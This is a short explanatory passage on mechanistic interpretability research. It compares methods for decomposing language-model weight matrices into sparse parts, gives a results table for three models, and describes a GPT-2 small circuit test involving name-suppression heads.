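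| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues decomposed a single matrix in each model, but the 2026 method was designed to decompose all matrices together, so their test may understate how well it works. The test still casts doubt on the claim that the method is ready for large models.

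Their own method learns sparse features of the activations at the same time as the parts of the weights. Each part belongs to one feature and is used only when that feature is active. The parts of each weight matrix have to reproduce that matrix's output, which gives a more direct training signal than reproducing the output of the whole model.

They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for a known circuit. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", partly because certain heads suppress the repeated name. Removing one query part and one key part from the weights of such a head substantially weakened the attention pattern that the suppression depends on. This is direct evidence that the two parts do what their labels describe, at least on prompts of this kind.

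Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. Their parts only have to match what each matrix does to the recorded activations, a formulation that includes transcoders as a special case. These parts are not guaranteed to describe the matrix on inputs unlike the training text, even though each looks like a piece of it.
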